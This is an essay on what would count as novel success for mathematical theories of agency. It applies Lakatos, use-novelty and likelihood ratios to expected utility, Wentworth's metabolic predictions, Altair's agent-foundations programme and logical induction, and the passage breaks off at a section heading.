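# What would count as novel success for mathematical theories of agency

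## Theories of agency and what makes a success novel

A mathematical theory of agency is an attempt to state, in definitions and theorems, what goals, beliefs and decisions are in any system that acts, such as an animal, a company or a computer program. In expected utility theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of some numerical score. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal learner that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved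 or refuted, so that no efficient betting strategy can win without limit against those probabilities while risking only a limited loss. Much recent work of this kind is called agent foundations, and it is usually motivated by AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

It is hard to tell when a mathematical theory of agency has succeeded. Astronomers can test a theory of gravity against the observed position of a planet, but theorems about agents can rarely be checked against a comparable measurement. A correct proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether any real system meets them. The central concepts can also be made to fit any behaviour. For any record of behaviour, we can define a score that is 1 for exactly that record and 0 for every other, so that the behaviour maximizes the score. A theory that can describe everything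 in this way never fails, so its successes are little evidence for it.

All of these theories use a few common terms. An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed, and any goal it has received, to its actions. The mouse's policy might be to turn left at the first fork unless the smell is stronger on the right. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. If the best possible policy finds the cheese in 95 runs out of 100 and the mouse finds it in 80, the mouse's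 regret is 15 runs in 100.

A world model is enough information to predict how the environment responds to actions, in the mouse's case which corridor each turn leads into. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain relations among observed ones. For example, if the smell of cheese grows stronger in two neighbouring corridors at once, the position of the cheese, which the mouse cannot see, explains why both changed together.

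### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over which successes should impress us. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London, gave an answer that suits unfinished theories because it judges a whole line of research rather than a single hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members will not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when observations conflict with the theory. Lakatos allowed these adjustments but judged a programme by what its successive versions predict. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts novel facts, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions are confirmed. It is degenerating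 if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

Lakatos used Newton's physics as his model of progress. Edmond Halley observed part of a comet's path, computed the rest of the ellipse from Newton's laws, and correctly predicted when and where the comet would return. As an example of decline, Lakatos chose Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest, and they explained each failed prediction only afterwards. Novelty in this sense depends partly on comparison, because a programme gets no credit for predicting what its rivals or common sense already led people to expect.

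Verdicts based on Lakatos's criteria are provisional. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. The Flynn effect, a large rise in scores from one generation to the next within the same populations, came to light thirteen years later. Heredity could not explain it, and the environmental programme took the lead. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a third category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating because an outside constraint delays them. A theory of agency might reasonably belong there if its claims concern systems that nobody can yet build or inspect, but only until such systems exist.

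### Temporal novelty and use-novelty

Lakatos's criterion depends on what counts as "novel". The standard test case is the orbit of Mercury, whose nearest point to the Sun, the perihelion, advances slightly with each revolution. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this advance per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known for decades that the actual figure was 45 ± 5 arcseconds larger when, in November 1915, Einstein derived an extra 43 from general relativity.

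By the standard of temporal novelty, Mercury's orbit did not support Einstein's theory. A fact is temporally novel if it was unknown when the theory was proposed. Karl Popper, who held that only risky predictions should count, is the usual source for this condition. But it makes the weight of the evidence depend on when astronomers happened to make their measurements. If they had measured Mercury carelessly until 1916, the same orbit would have strongly supported the same theory.

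Elie Zahar proposed a different condition in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called a fact novel if it did not belong to the problem-situation that governed the theory's construction, and he gave Mercury's orbit as an example. Michael Gardner later pointed out that the example fits a different idea called use-novelty, which counts a fact as novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory, even if everybody knew it. Accommodation is the opposite, fitting a theory to facts already in hand.

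Gardner's correction matters because Mercury was part of Einstein's problem-situation. The Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* traces his interest in the anomaly back to a letter of 1907. Whether he used the anomaly to construct general relativity is less clear. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, says the details of the orbit played no role. But Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe some 50 pages of calculations, most of them from June 1913, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory on Mercury. They got 18 arcseconds instead of the roughly 45 they needed. (An error in the Sun's mass had at first given them 1,821.) They looked for other effects that might supply the missing 25 or so and found none, but Einstein kept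 the earlier version. In November 1915, after dropping it, he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for doing so.

Mercury's known orbit helped to discredit the predecessor of general relativity, but it did not set any quantity in general relativity itself, whose equations have no parameter that could be adjusted to give 43 arcseconds per century. In Worrall's mature view, a fact can be use-novel even if the theory's author already knew it, as long as the theory did not need it. Mercury's orbit therefore remains a use-novel success on this view. The criterion is also easier to apply, because checking a finished theory for adjustable parameters is easier than reconstructing what its author had in mind.

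Mayo (2014) distinguishes another sense of novelty, in which a fact is novel if no available rival theory already predicted it. Mercury's orbit is novel in this sense too, because Newtonian physics, in any straightforward form, predicted it incorrectly.

### Why novelty might matter, and why it might not

How a theory came to fit its evidence matters partly because scientists can adjust a theory ad hoc to fit what they already know. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight on burning, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. The patched theory fitted the data but agreed with nothing else that people knew about substances. A scientist who makes such a patch may sincerely think it natural, and her colleagues may be unable to tell whether it is ad hoc, so the mere fact that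 she was fitting known data is a reason for caution that doesn't apply to a successful prediction.

Worrall has sharpened the point with an example from optics. Light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits a distance *d* apart and makes bright and dark fringes on a screen at distance *D*. According to the wave theory of light, if *X* is the distance from the central fringe to the next, the wavelength is λ = *dX*/√(*X*² + *D*²). A physicist who measures *X* can therefore calculate λ. If light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for that particular wavelength, but it is not evidence that light is a wave, because the wave theory doesn't specify λ and the measurement was used to determine it. Once λ is fixed, any later experimental result that the theory predicts correctly does support the theory itself.

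Overfitting gives a second reason. Data contain noise, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit the noise as well as the pattern, and so predict new measurements badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to correct for this by taking the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracting *k*, the number of adjustable parameters. The result is an unbiased estimate, up to scale, of how well the model will predict new data. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to argue that prediction is often a sign of not having overfitted. But they added that if one can see both theories and compute both scores, it makes no further difference who predicted the data and who accommodated them.

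That restriction is close to the main doubt about the whole idea, which is that only the logical relation between theory and evidence should matter. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mostly impress the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds provide the extra support. Colin Howson added simple counterexamples. In one, someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, finds that 30 per cent are black, and concludes that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this conclusion very well, even though it comes entirely from them.

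The doubt defeats the claim that prediction has intrinsic merit, but not the weaker claim that a history of prediction is a sign of good features that are hard to inspect directly. Few philosophers reject the weaker claim, and it is enough for theories of agency. The definitions in these theories leave a lot of room for adjustment, and outsiders can seldom measure how much, so it is worth knowing whether someone chose the definitions already knowing the result.

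### Comparing a theory with its rivals

Both sides of that argument can accept a calculation that does not mention dates or motives. Suppose a theory gives an outcome probability 0.9 and its rivals give it 0.1. If the outcome occurs, it favours the theory 9 to 1. If the rivals give it 0.8, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, about 1.1, and the outcome hardly favours the theory at all, however precisely its author predicted it. Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a change of opinion:

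odds after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome | theory) / P(outcome | rivals)

Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 4 for the theory ends with odds of 9 to 4 in the first case and about 1.1 to 4 in the second. The difference depends on how probable the result would be if the theory were false. Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false, concerns the same probability. So does Worrall's remark about the precession of the equinoxes, the slow turning of the Earth's axis. Newton's theory and Einstein's both explain it easily, so it supports both but doesn't help in choosing between them.

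The ratio also shows what is wrong with tuning a theory to a known outcome. Suppose a theory has an adjustable parameter with ten settings, each of which makes a different one of ten outcomes nearly certain. Once its author has seen the outcome and chosen the matching setting, the theory gives that outcome a probability near 1. But if nothing in the theory favoured one setting over another, it gave each outcome a probability of only about 0.1 beforehand, and 0.1 is the number to use in the ratio when judging the theory as a whole. The calculation therefore accounts for use-novelty without requiring any judgement about the author's state of mind.

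The numbers will nearly always be rough. For theories of agency, the denominator is harder to estimate, and people often leave it out. It represents what a well-informed person without the theory would have expected, and that person may know a good deal about evolution, statistics or machine learning.

### Four standards, applied to theorems

Four kinds of achievement might count as novel success for a theory of agency: solving a problem it was not built for, unifying puzzles that had seemed separate, yielding results that other fields use, and predicting properties of trained neural networks. The philosophy above was developed for theories about planets and light, whereas theories of agency mostly produce theorems. A proved theorem has probability 1 under every theory of agency, so the likelihood ratio between any two theories is 1 and the theorem's truth is not evidence for one over the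 other.

A proof also doesn't establish the axioms it starts from. Bertrand Russell suggested that people believe some axioms of mathematics chiefly because of what follows from them, which would let theorems support axioms much as observations support a physical theory. Lakatos disagreed in his early work, holding that false consequences can refute axioms but true ones can't establish them. Martin and Hjortland (2020) are closer to Russell. In *Logical Predictivism*, they argue that even theories of logic can gain support through prediction and explanation. If they are right, a theory of agency can too, but the surprise can't be that the theorem is true. It might instead be that definitions made for one purpose also serve another, or that real systems meet conditions nobody designed them to meet.

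One kind of novel success is *solving a problem the theory was not built for*. In physics, this means accounting for an observation that was not used to build the theory. In mathematics, it means solving a problem that played no part in the choice of definitions. Mathematics also has its own form of ad hoc adjustment, which is to change definitions to exclude counterexamples. Lakatos traced this through the history of a formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where the letters count corners, edges and faces. The formula fails for a picture frame, whose hole brings the total to 0. One can save it by restricting it to "normal" solids without holes, then excluding each further counterexample until the theorem covers exactly those solids for which it is true. Someone could likewise protect a theorem that every competent agent has a world model by revising "competent" until only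 systems with world models qualified.

To count as a novel success, a theory of agency should also solve a problem that people outside its programme already wanted solved. Lakatos complained that Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories, ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from urns. Carnap had solved many problems along the way, but his own programme had created most of them. Lakatos did give full credit for solving an unintended problem when it mattered more than the intended one.

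*Unification* means using one set of assumptions to derive results that had seemed unrelated. This is easy to fake with theorems, because anyone can combine the axioms needed for one result with those needed for another, and both results follow from the combined list. Marc Lange, borrowing a term from Nelson Goodman, describes such a list as an arbitrary conjunction, meaning that evidence for one part lends no credibility to the rest. A real unification needs assumptions that help derive several results at once, and there are competing proposals for measuring how much they contribute.

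The philosophical case for counting *results that other fields use* as a success is fairly strong. *Aimless Progress and the Myth of the Constitution-Promotion Distinction*, by bakshi, argues that methods count as scientific progress although a method is neither true nor false. About eighty of the hundred most cited scientific papers are exclusively about methods or techniques, and Einstein's 1905 papers are not on the list. Other fields can adopt a theorem in the same way. But a biologist who borrows an inequality from a theory of agency has shown that the inequality is useful, and may not care whether the theory is right about agents. Adoption counts for more when the borrowers rely on the theory's own concepts, and when they had no ready substitute.

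*Predicting properties of trained networks* looks most like ordinary science, although whether a theory of agency has to make predictions is itself disputed. To apply a theorem to a network, someone has to argue that the network meets the theorem's conditions, at least approximately, and choose a measurement that stands for "belief" or "world model" in the network's weights. These bridging assumptions are a protective belt in Lakatos's sense, because if the measurement fails, researchers can blame the assumptions and the theorem remains true. If it succeeds, it is still uncertain whether the theory deserves credit, since anyone who knows that a network has learned to predict its inputs already expects to find something in it that is useful for prediction. The theory gains on its rivals only where it implies something more specific, such as a definite geometric arrangement of the network's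 internal states, and where its author fixed the bridging assumptions before taking the measurement.

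## Whether a theory of agency has to make predictions

In a long online conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether expected utility theory had ever predicted anything. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed that a sufficiently capable AI would plan consistently towards goals, roughly as the theory describes, and that this would make it extremely dangerous. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the argument relied heavily on one abstraction, and he asked which successful predictions people had made with it.

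### Ngo's request and Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky answered that expected utility theory had made few advance predictions, because people had already reached its predictions on shallower grounds. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy orgasms. This isn't an advance prediction, since everyone already knew it. Yudkowsky still considered it strong evidence, because without evolution there is no reason for organisms to want things connected with reproduction rather than, say, with rolling down hills. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and try to get what they want through events they expect. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, she will look for another.

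Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he worried that people overestimate how strong that evidence is, especially when the theory is elegant. He thought that making predictions that could fail was almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky had pointed out that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from. Ngo thought this made the lack of predictions worse, since a theory of intelligent agency should have had some success with those two.

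Ngo also expected deep theories to prove useful in unforeseen places. His example was probability theory, particularly the central limit theorem (roughly, that the sum of many small independent quantities follows a bell curve). Yudkowsky replied that by this standard every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer, would count as a successful prediction, which seemed to him too easy a test. Ngo found such examples better than nothing, but thought they depended on shallower properties of the theory.

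Yudkowsky is right that a known fact can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity by the standard of use-novelty. He is also right that knowing a fact is different from having a rival explanation of it. But his everyday examples don't involve the distinctive part of expected utility theory, which is the consistent weighting of outcomes by their probabilities. Someone who follows habits, and tries something else when a habit stops working, would also look for a new way to make money, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

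He did offer one prediction with more content. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources among competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, but researchers have since begun to test language models for consistent preferences.

### Thermodynamics and cultural evolution

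Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than he would in physics. If the subject had been thermodynamics, he said, he would have dismissed the opposing view as a perpetual motion machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who has to guess which way is north and should walk less confidently than a person with a map.

In the comments on the published conversation, one reader made a stronger case from thermodynamics. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics. Anyone who understands the connection cannot coherently imagine a universe just like ours except that energy is not conserved. A complaint about missing predictions would then be irrelevant, and a critic would have to attack the derivation or its premises. This is a good argument about energy, but applying it to AI requires the premise that future systems will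 meet the conditions of the theorems about utility, which Ngo doubted.

Ngo himself compared expected utility to cultural evolution. He had no doubt that the phenomenon of cultural evolution is real and crucial to human history, but he thought calling it a kind of evolution was closer to an evocative metaphor than to a truth that would hold in very unfamiliar circumstances, such as a world in which AIs shape culture. Similarly, he thought expected utility was well defined in limited artificial settings and depended on vague intuition everywhere else.

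Yudkowsky objected that it would have been odd to ask Newton for proof that calculus is powerful, when the sensible question was how he knew that the planets fitted his equations. Ngo accepted this for calculus, because its application to the planets leaves little room for confusion. But he said that where a theory's application is vague, advance predictions let outsiders, who don't have the theorist's intuitions, tell a precise idea from a metaphor. This is his best argument, because it doesn't assume that every theory must predict something new.

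### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, responded in the comments with a prediction about metabolism. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, since its surroundings sometimes contain more of one and sometimes more of the other. If converting A to B and back uses energy, running both reactions at once wastes it, so the bacterium should suppress one of them. Wentworth extended this to any number of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, one can assign a value to each metabolite (a small molecule the cell makes or uses up) such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose reactants have more total value than its products. He had seen no empirical results on this, so he offered it as an advance prediction.

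The rule is easiest to examine in a single cycle. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which releases it on splitting into ADP and phosphate, written P here. Suppose that turning A into B costs one ATP and that turning B back into A costs nothing:

A + ATP → B + ADP + P

B → A

One round trip leaves A and B as they were and splits one ATP. Write v(A) for the value of A, and so on. If both reactions run, the rule requires that neither lowers the total value:

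v(B) + v(ADP) + v(P) ≥ v(A) + v(ATP)

v(A) ≥ v(B)

When we add these two lines, A and B cancel, leaving:

v(ADP) + v(P) ≥ v(ATP)

The wasteful cycle therefore breaks the rule only if ATP is worth more than ADP and phosphate together. Wentworth plainly assumed this when he called the cycle a waste, but he left it out of his general statement that some assignment of values exists. Without that assumption, the statement holds whatever the cell does, because giving every metabolite the value 0 always satisfies the rule.

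Even if we exclude the zeros by requiring every running reaction to raise the total value, the second law of thermodynamics guarantees that suitable values exist. Each substance in a mixture has a chemical potential, which is the free energy that a little more of it would add. At constant temperature and pressure, a reaction makes net progress only in the direction that lowers the total chemical potential. If we define value as minus the chemical potential, every net reaction raises the total value.

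Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the potentials are 0 for A, 20 for B, 50 for ATP, and 0 for ADP and phosphate together. The first reaction lowers the total from 50 to 20, and the second lowers it from 20 to 0. Both therefore raise the value, so the cell can use up ATP in this cycle indefinitely without breaking the rule, and so could a mixture of the same chemicals in a test tube. In this scheme ATP has a value of −50, which is lower than the value of 0 for its waste products, ADP and phosphate.

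The prediction gets its content from the further condition that ATP is worth more than ADP and phosphate. This contradicts the inequalities above, so at least one of the two reactions must be switched off. The condition comes from knowing what cells need ATP for, or from assuming that they are trying to grow, and doesn't follow from utility theory.

### The same prediction in biology

Biologists had worked out a version of this rule years earlier. *Duality, thermodynamics, and the linear programming problem in constraint-based models of metabolism* (Warren and Jones, 2007) studies models that find the reaction rates at which a cell grows fastest while producing each metabolite exactly as fast as it uses it. Problems of this form have a dual problem, whose solution assigns a value to each constraint, and so here to each metabolite. Warren and Jones showed that in the optimal solution, any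 reaction that would lower the total value carries no flow. Apart from growth itself, the reactions that do run leave the total unchanged, whereas in real thermodynamics a running reaction always lowers the total chemical potential. The difference comes from the assumption that the cell maximizes growth, which they describe as seemingly "pure biology".

In *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes*, Liebermeister (2014) also accounted for the resources a cell uses to make enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions. In his theory, a reaction that runs must raise the total value by enough to offset the resources used to make its enzyme, unless the reaction is useful in itself. He proved that suitable values exist exactly when the cell is running no "futile mode", a set of reactions that could keep going on their own without any benefit. What counts as a benefit depends on the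 goal the modeller gives the cell.

Liebermeister's main example is a real A–B cycle, in which one enzyme, PFK, moves a phosphate from ATP onto a sugar and another, FBP, takes it off again. The cycle is futile if ATP is worth more than ADP and phosphate, but it may be useful if the cell benefits from the heat. In a model of yeast central metabolism, he counted 303,894 minimal futile modes, all of which thermodynamics permits. Assuming that the cell values ATP therefore rules out a great deal that physics allows. He also suggested that cells should regulate the enzymes that take part in the largest number of futile modes. PFK and FBP, which cells were already known to regulate, were among the top candidates.

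So the prediction was not new in 2021, and the people who first made it didn't need a general theory of agency. A biologist who expects natural selection to favour efficient cells will also expect those cells to avoid wasteful cycles, so expected utility theory has almost no advantage here. Wentworth called his predictions trivial for anyone who understands the theory deeply, since they amount only to the claim that organisms don't waste resources.

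He regarded the rule for metabolites as utility theory without the "expected", because it involves no probabilities. For the full theory he sketched a second prediction, about resources that an organism stores, such as fat. The present value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its values in the environments that might come next, with the same weights for every resource. Suppose a unit of fat will be worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, and the organism now treats it as worth 4. This fits a weight of 1/4 on famine, since 10/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 4. One resource alone can't test the prediction, because any present value between 2 and 10 fits some weight. But if a unit of glycogen, a stored carbohydrate, will be worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, the same weights require its present value to be 3. This is a more demanding prediction than the first, although testing it would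 require an independent way to measure the values.

### Bacteria that waste energy

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of either prediction since, but bacteria do run wasteful cycles. *Controlled burn* (Jakowec and Finkel, 2025) reviews several cases. *Streptococcus cremoris*, when short of lactose and the amino acid leucine, runs the PFK and FBP reactions together and burns ATP. *Fibrobacter succinogenes*, which lives in the stomachs of cattle, stores glycogen and breaks it down at the same time.

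Waste can also be large even when no one has identified the reactions responsible. Vasilakou, van Loosdrecht and Wahl (2020), in *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics*, gave *E. coli* glucose for 20 seconds in every 400 instead of continuously. The cells made 30 per cent less biomass from their glucose without releasing more by-products, so the researchers inferred that some reactions were wasting energy.

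Wentworth expected his rule to be an approximation, with exceptions that would be common in signalling networks but mostly not a problem in metabolism. He predicted that when the rule fails, a closer look will usually show that the organism is getting something useful that biologists hadn't noticed. If biologists look and find nothing, that should count heavily against expected utility theory.

Another reader compared this reasoning to a physicist's response to an engine that seems to exceed the maximum efficiency thermodynamics allows. The physicist would suspect a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics. But physicists can check for a hidden source by measuring the heat and work that go in and out of the engine. Biologists have no comparable measurement of usefulness, and they have many possible uses to choose from. Jakowec and Finkel mention getting rid of surplus energy,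 making enzymes more sensitive to control, producing heat that might hinder viruses, switching faster between foods, and signalling. Someone can nearly always suggest a function for a wasteful cycle, so the suggestion alone is weak support for Wentworth's claim.

A better test is to remove the cycle and see whether the cells do worse. When *E. coli* stops growing for lack of food, it makes a sugar called trehalose, moves it out of the cell's interior and splits it into glucose. It then takes the glucose back in and makes trehalose again. The cycle uses ATP. Finkel's laboratory deleted the gene for the enzyme that splits trehalose. The mutants had more ATP, and they outcompeted the normal bacteria in mixed cultures.

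By itself, this result counts against the fallback claim. Jakowec and Finkel think the cycle may let a cell monitor its own carbon supply, which could outweigh its drawbacks outside the laboratory. *Synergistic interactions between glycogen and trehalose mediate adaptation to the stationary phase* reports that glycogen and trehalose metabolism matter for survival once growth has stopped, but this doesn't show that the cycle is useful, since cells might benefit from trehalose without constantly remaking it. A defender of the claim can always appeal to untested conditions. For a fair test, someone would have to name in advance both the function and the conditions in which cells lacking the cycle should lose to cells that have it.

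Even a success would mostly support evolutionary biology, which also leads us to expect that habits with drawbacks usually bring benefits that outweigh them. Finding hardly any useless cycles would be more surprising, because evolutionary biologists expect some waste to survive natural selection.

### Altair's case for working without experiments

Unlike Wentworth, who tried to meet Ngo's request, Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field doesn't need experiments at its present stage. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. The definitions have to capture real agents, which in his view distinguishes the work from ordinary mathematics. He also distinguishes it from ordinary science, because the powerful artificial agents that concern him don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and he thinks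 current AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it.

Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. He also mentions cosmologists, who have a precise theory of the early universe although they cannot intervene in it. This second example is weaker, since cosmologists depend on many observations that could have contradicted their theory.

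The longest critical comment on the essay was about selection effects. People tell stories about abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful, but not about the far larger amount that never did. The choice of computation as a model has the same problem, since computation may be unusually easy to define, and many other intuitive concepts have resisted neat formal treatment. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models can both be studied and behave somewhat like agents. If a theory has no implications for either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first very powerful AI. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which deals with energies far beyond the reach of experiment.

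A defender replied with a list of ideas that came more from thought than from experiment, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's suggestion that hereditary material is a crystal without a repeating pattern. The defender added that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few very valuable successes can justify a method that usually fails. The critic answered that such theories succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them. This objection is fair for relativity and heredity, but much less so for Turing machines, which are closer to what Altair hopes to produce.

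Even so, Alan Turing's work could be tested in another way, by whether it answered a question other mathematicians already had. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but after two commenters corrected him, Altair agreed that he wasn't sure of this. Turing's 1936 paper answered the mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of formal logic are provable. Other mathematicians could therefore see that Turing's definition of computation had achieved something before anyone built a machine from it.

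Altair's replies narrowed the disagreement considerably. He said that he constantly asks whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he didn't have one, and he thought it might take a few more. He was asking for more time, which is easier to grant than an exemption from testing. But his programme only partly fits Branahl's category of programmes held up by an outside constraint, because some agents are available to study now.

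One participant in the discussion had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, which favours simple patterns much as AIXI favours simple environments. He said they did, though he called the evidence very loose. Someone who knew only that language models learn to continue many kinds of pattern might have expected the same result.

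### True names

In 2022 Wentworth proposed a way to judge a definition without waiting for experiments. People often measure something they care about by a stand-in, and the stand-in fails once someone optimizes for it, as when teachers who are paid for test scores teach only the test. Wentworth calls a definition the "true name" of a concept if it still matches the concept under heavy optimization. His example is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

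I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p stands for probability. Suppose that a program must not reveal a secret number X through its output Y, and that its designers measure leakage by correlation. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the program output Y = X². The correlation is 0, yet anyone who sees the output knows whether the secret is 0. An automated search for useful programs with no correlation could easily select one like this. The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, which reveals the leak. Mutual information is 0 only when X and Y are independent, and then seeing Y does not help anyone guess X, whatever method they use.

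Ngo might welcome how demanding this standard is, because a bad definition is likely to fail when a capable opponent looks for loopholes. But the guarantee covers only the variables in the formula, so a program could still leak the secret through its running time. Mutual information is also the wrong measure for ordinary encryption, because an encrypted message much longer than its key can have high mutual information with the original even though nobody can feasibly decode it without the key. The right definition therefore depends partly on what people need it for. No definition of "goal" or "agent" yet comes with a comparable guarantee.

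## Theorems that solve unplanned problems or unify separate puzzles

Theories of belief have come closer to Turing's kind of success than theories of goals have. Statisticians and philosophers had long wanted to know how someone with limited time should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A long enough calculation would prove this, so it is a theorem. Every statement implies every theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this difficulty in 1950. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in *New report* that there was still no satisfactory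 theory of such reasoning.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes one condition on a reasoner's probabilities and derives a long list of desirable properties from it. This is probably the best example of unification in agent foundations.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

The condition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. Prices may change every day, while a slow process publishes more and more theorems. A trader is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

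Garrabrant and colleagues need to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, so they consider every assignment of "true" and "false" that elementary logic and the theorems published so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

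For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and gains 50 cents on every later day, so these prices fail the criterion.

Prices that meet the criterion are hard to find because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, if a sentence means "my own price today is below 50 cents", a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above profits at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

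Their construction first deals with a single trader. It takes any set of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This procedure is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that it leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit whatever turns out to be true. A computer can search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, so the trader's total gain is never more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1.

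The construction combines all efficient traders into a single large trader. It numbers the traders, makes a copy of each one for every whole-dollar budget, and gives the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weighted losses of all the copies can total at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings. Since the prices limit the combined trader's gains to $1, no trader on the list can exploit the market.

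### Deriving the properties

Most of the proofs then assume that the prices lack some desirable property, describe an efficient trader who would profit from the fault, and conclude that the fault cannot exist.

If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. So every price eventually settles. If the price of a sentence that nobody can ever refute fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit, and it would always remain possible for all of them to pay out. So the price must stay above some positive level.

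Consider a sequence of sentences of the form "this very distant digit of π is a 7", and suppose that the frequency of true sentences is about 10 per cent in any selection made by an efficient method. If the price were repeatedly 8 cents on the day each sentence came up, a trader who bought then would gain 2 cents per share on average. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents.

If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, then 100 per cent of any selection from it is true, so the same result implies that the prices approach $1. The proofs may be so long that the theorems are proved only centuries after the prices have risen. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before he could prove them.

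### Which properties were planned

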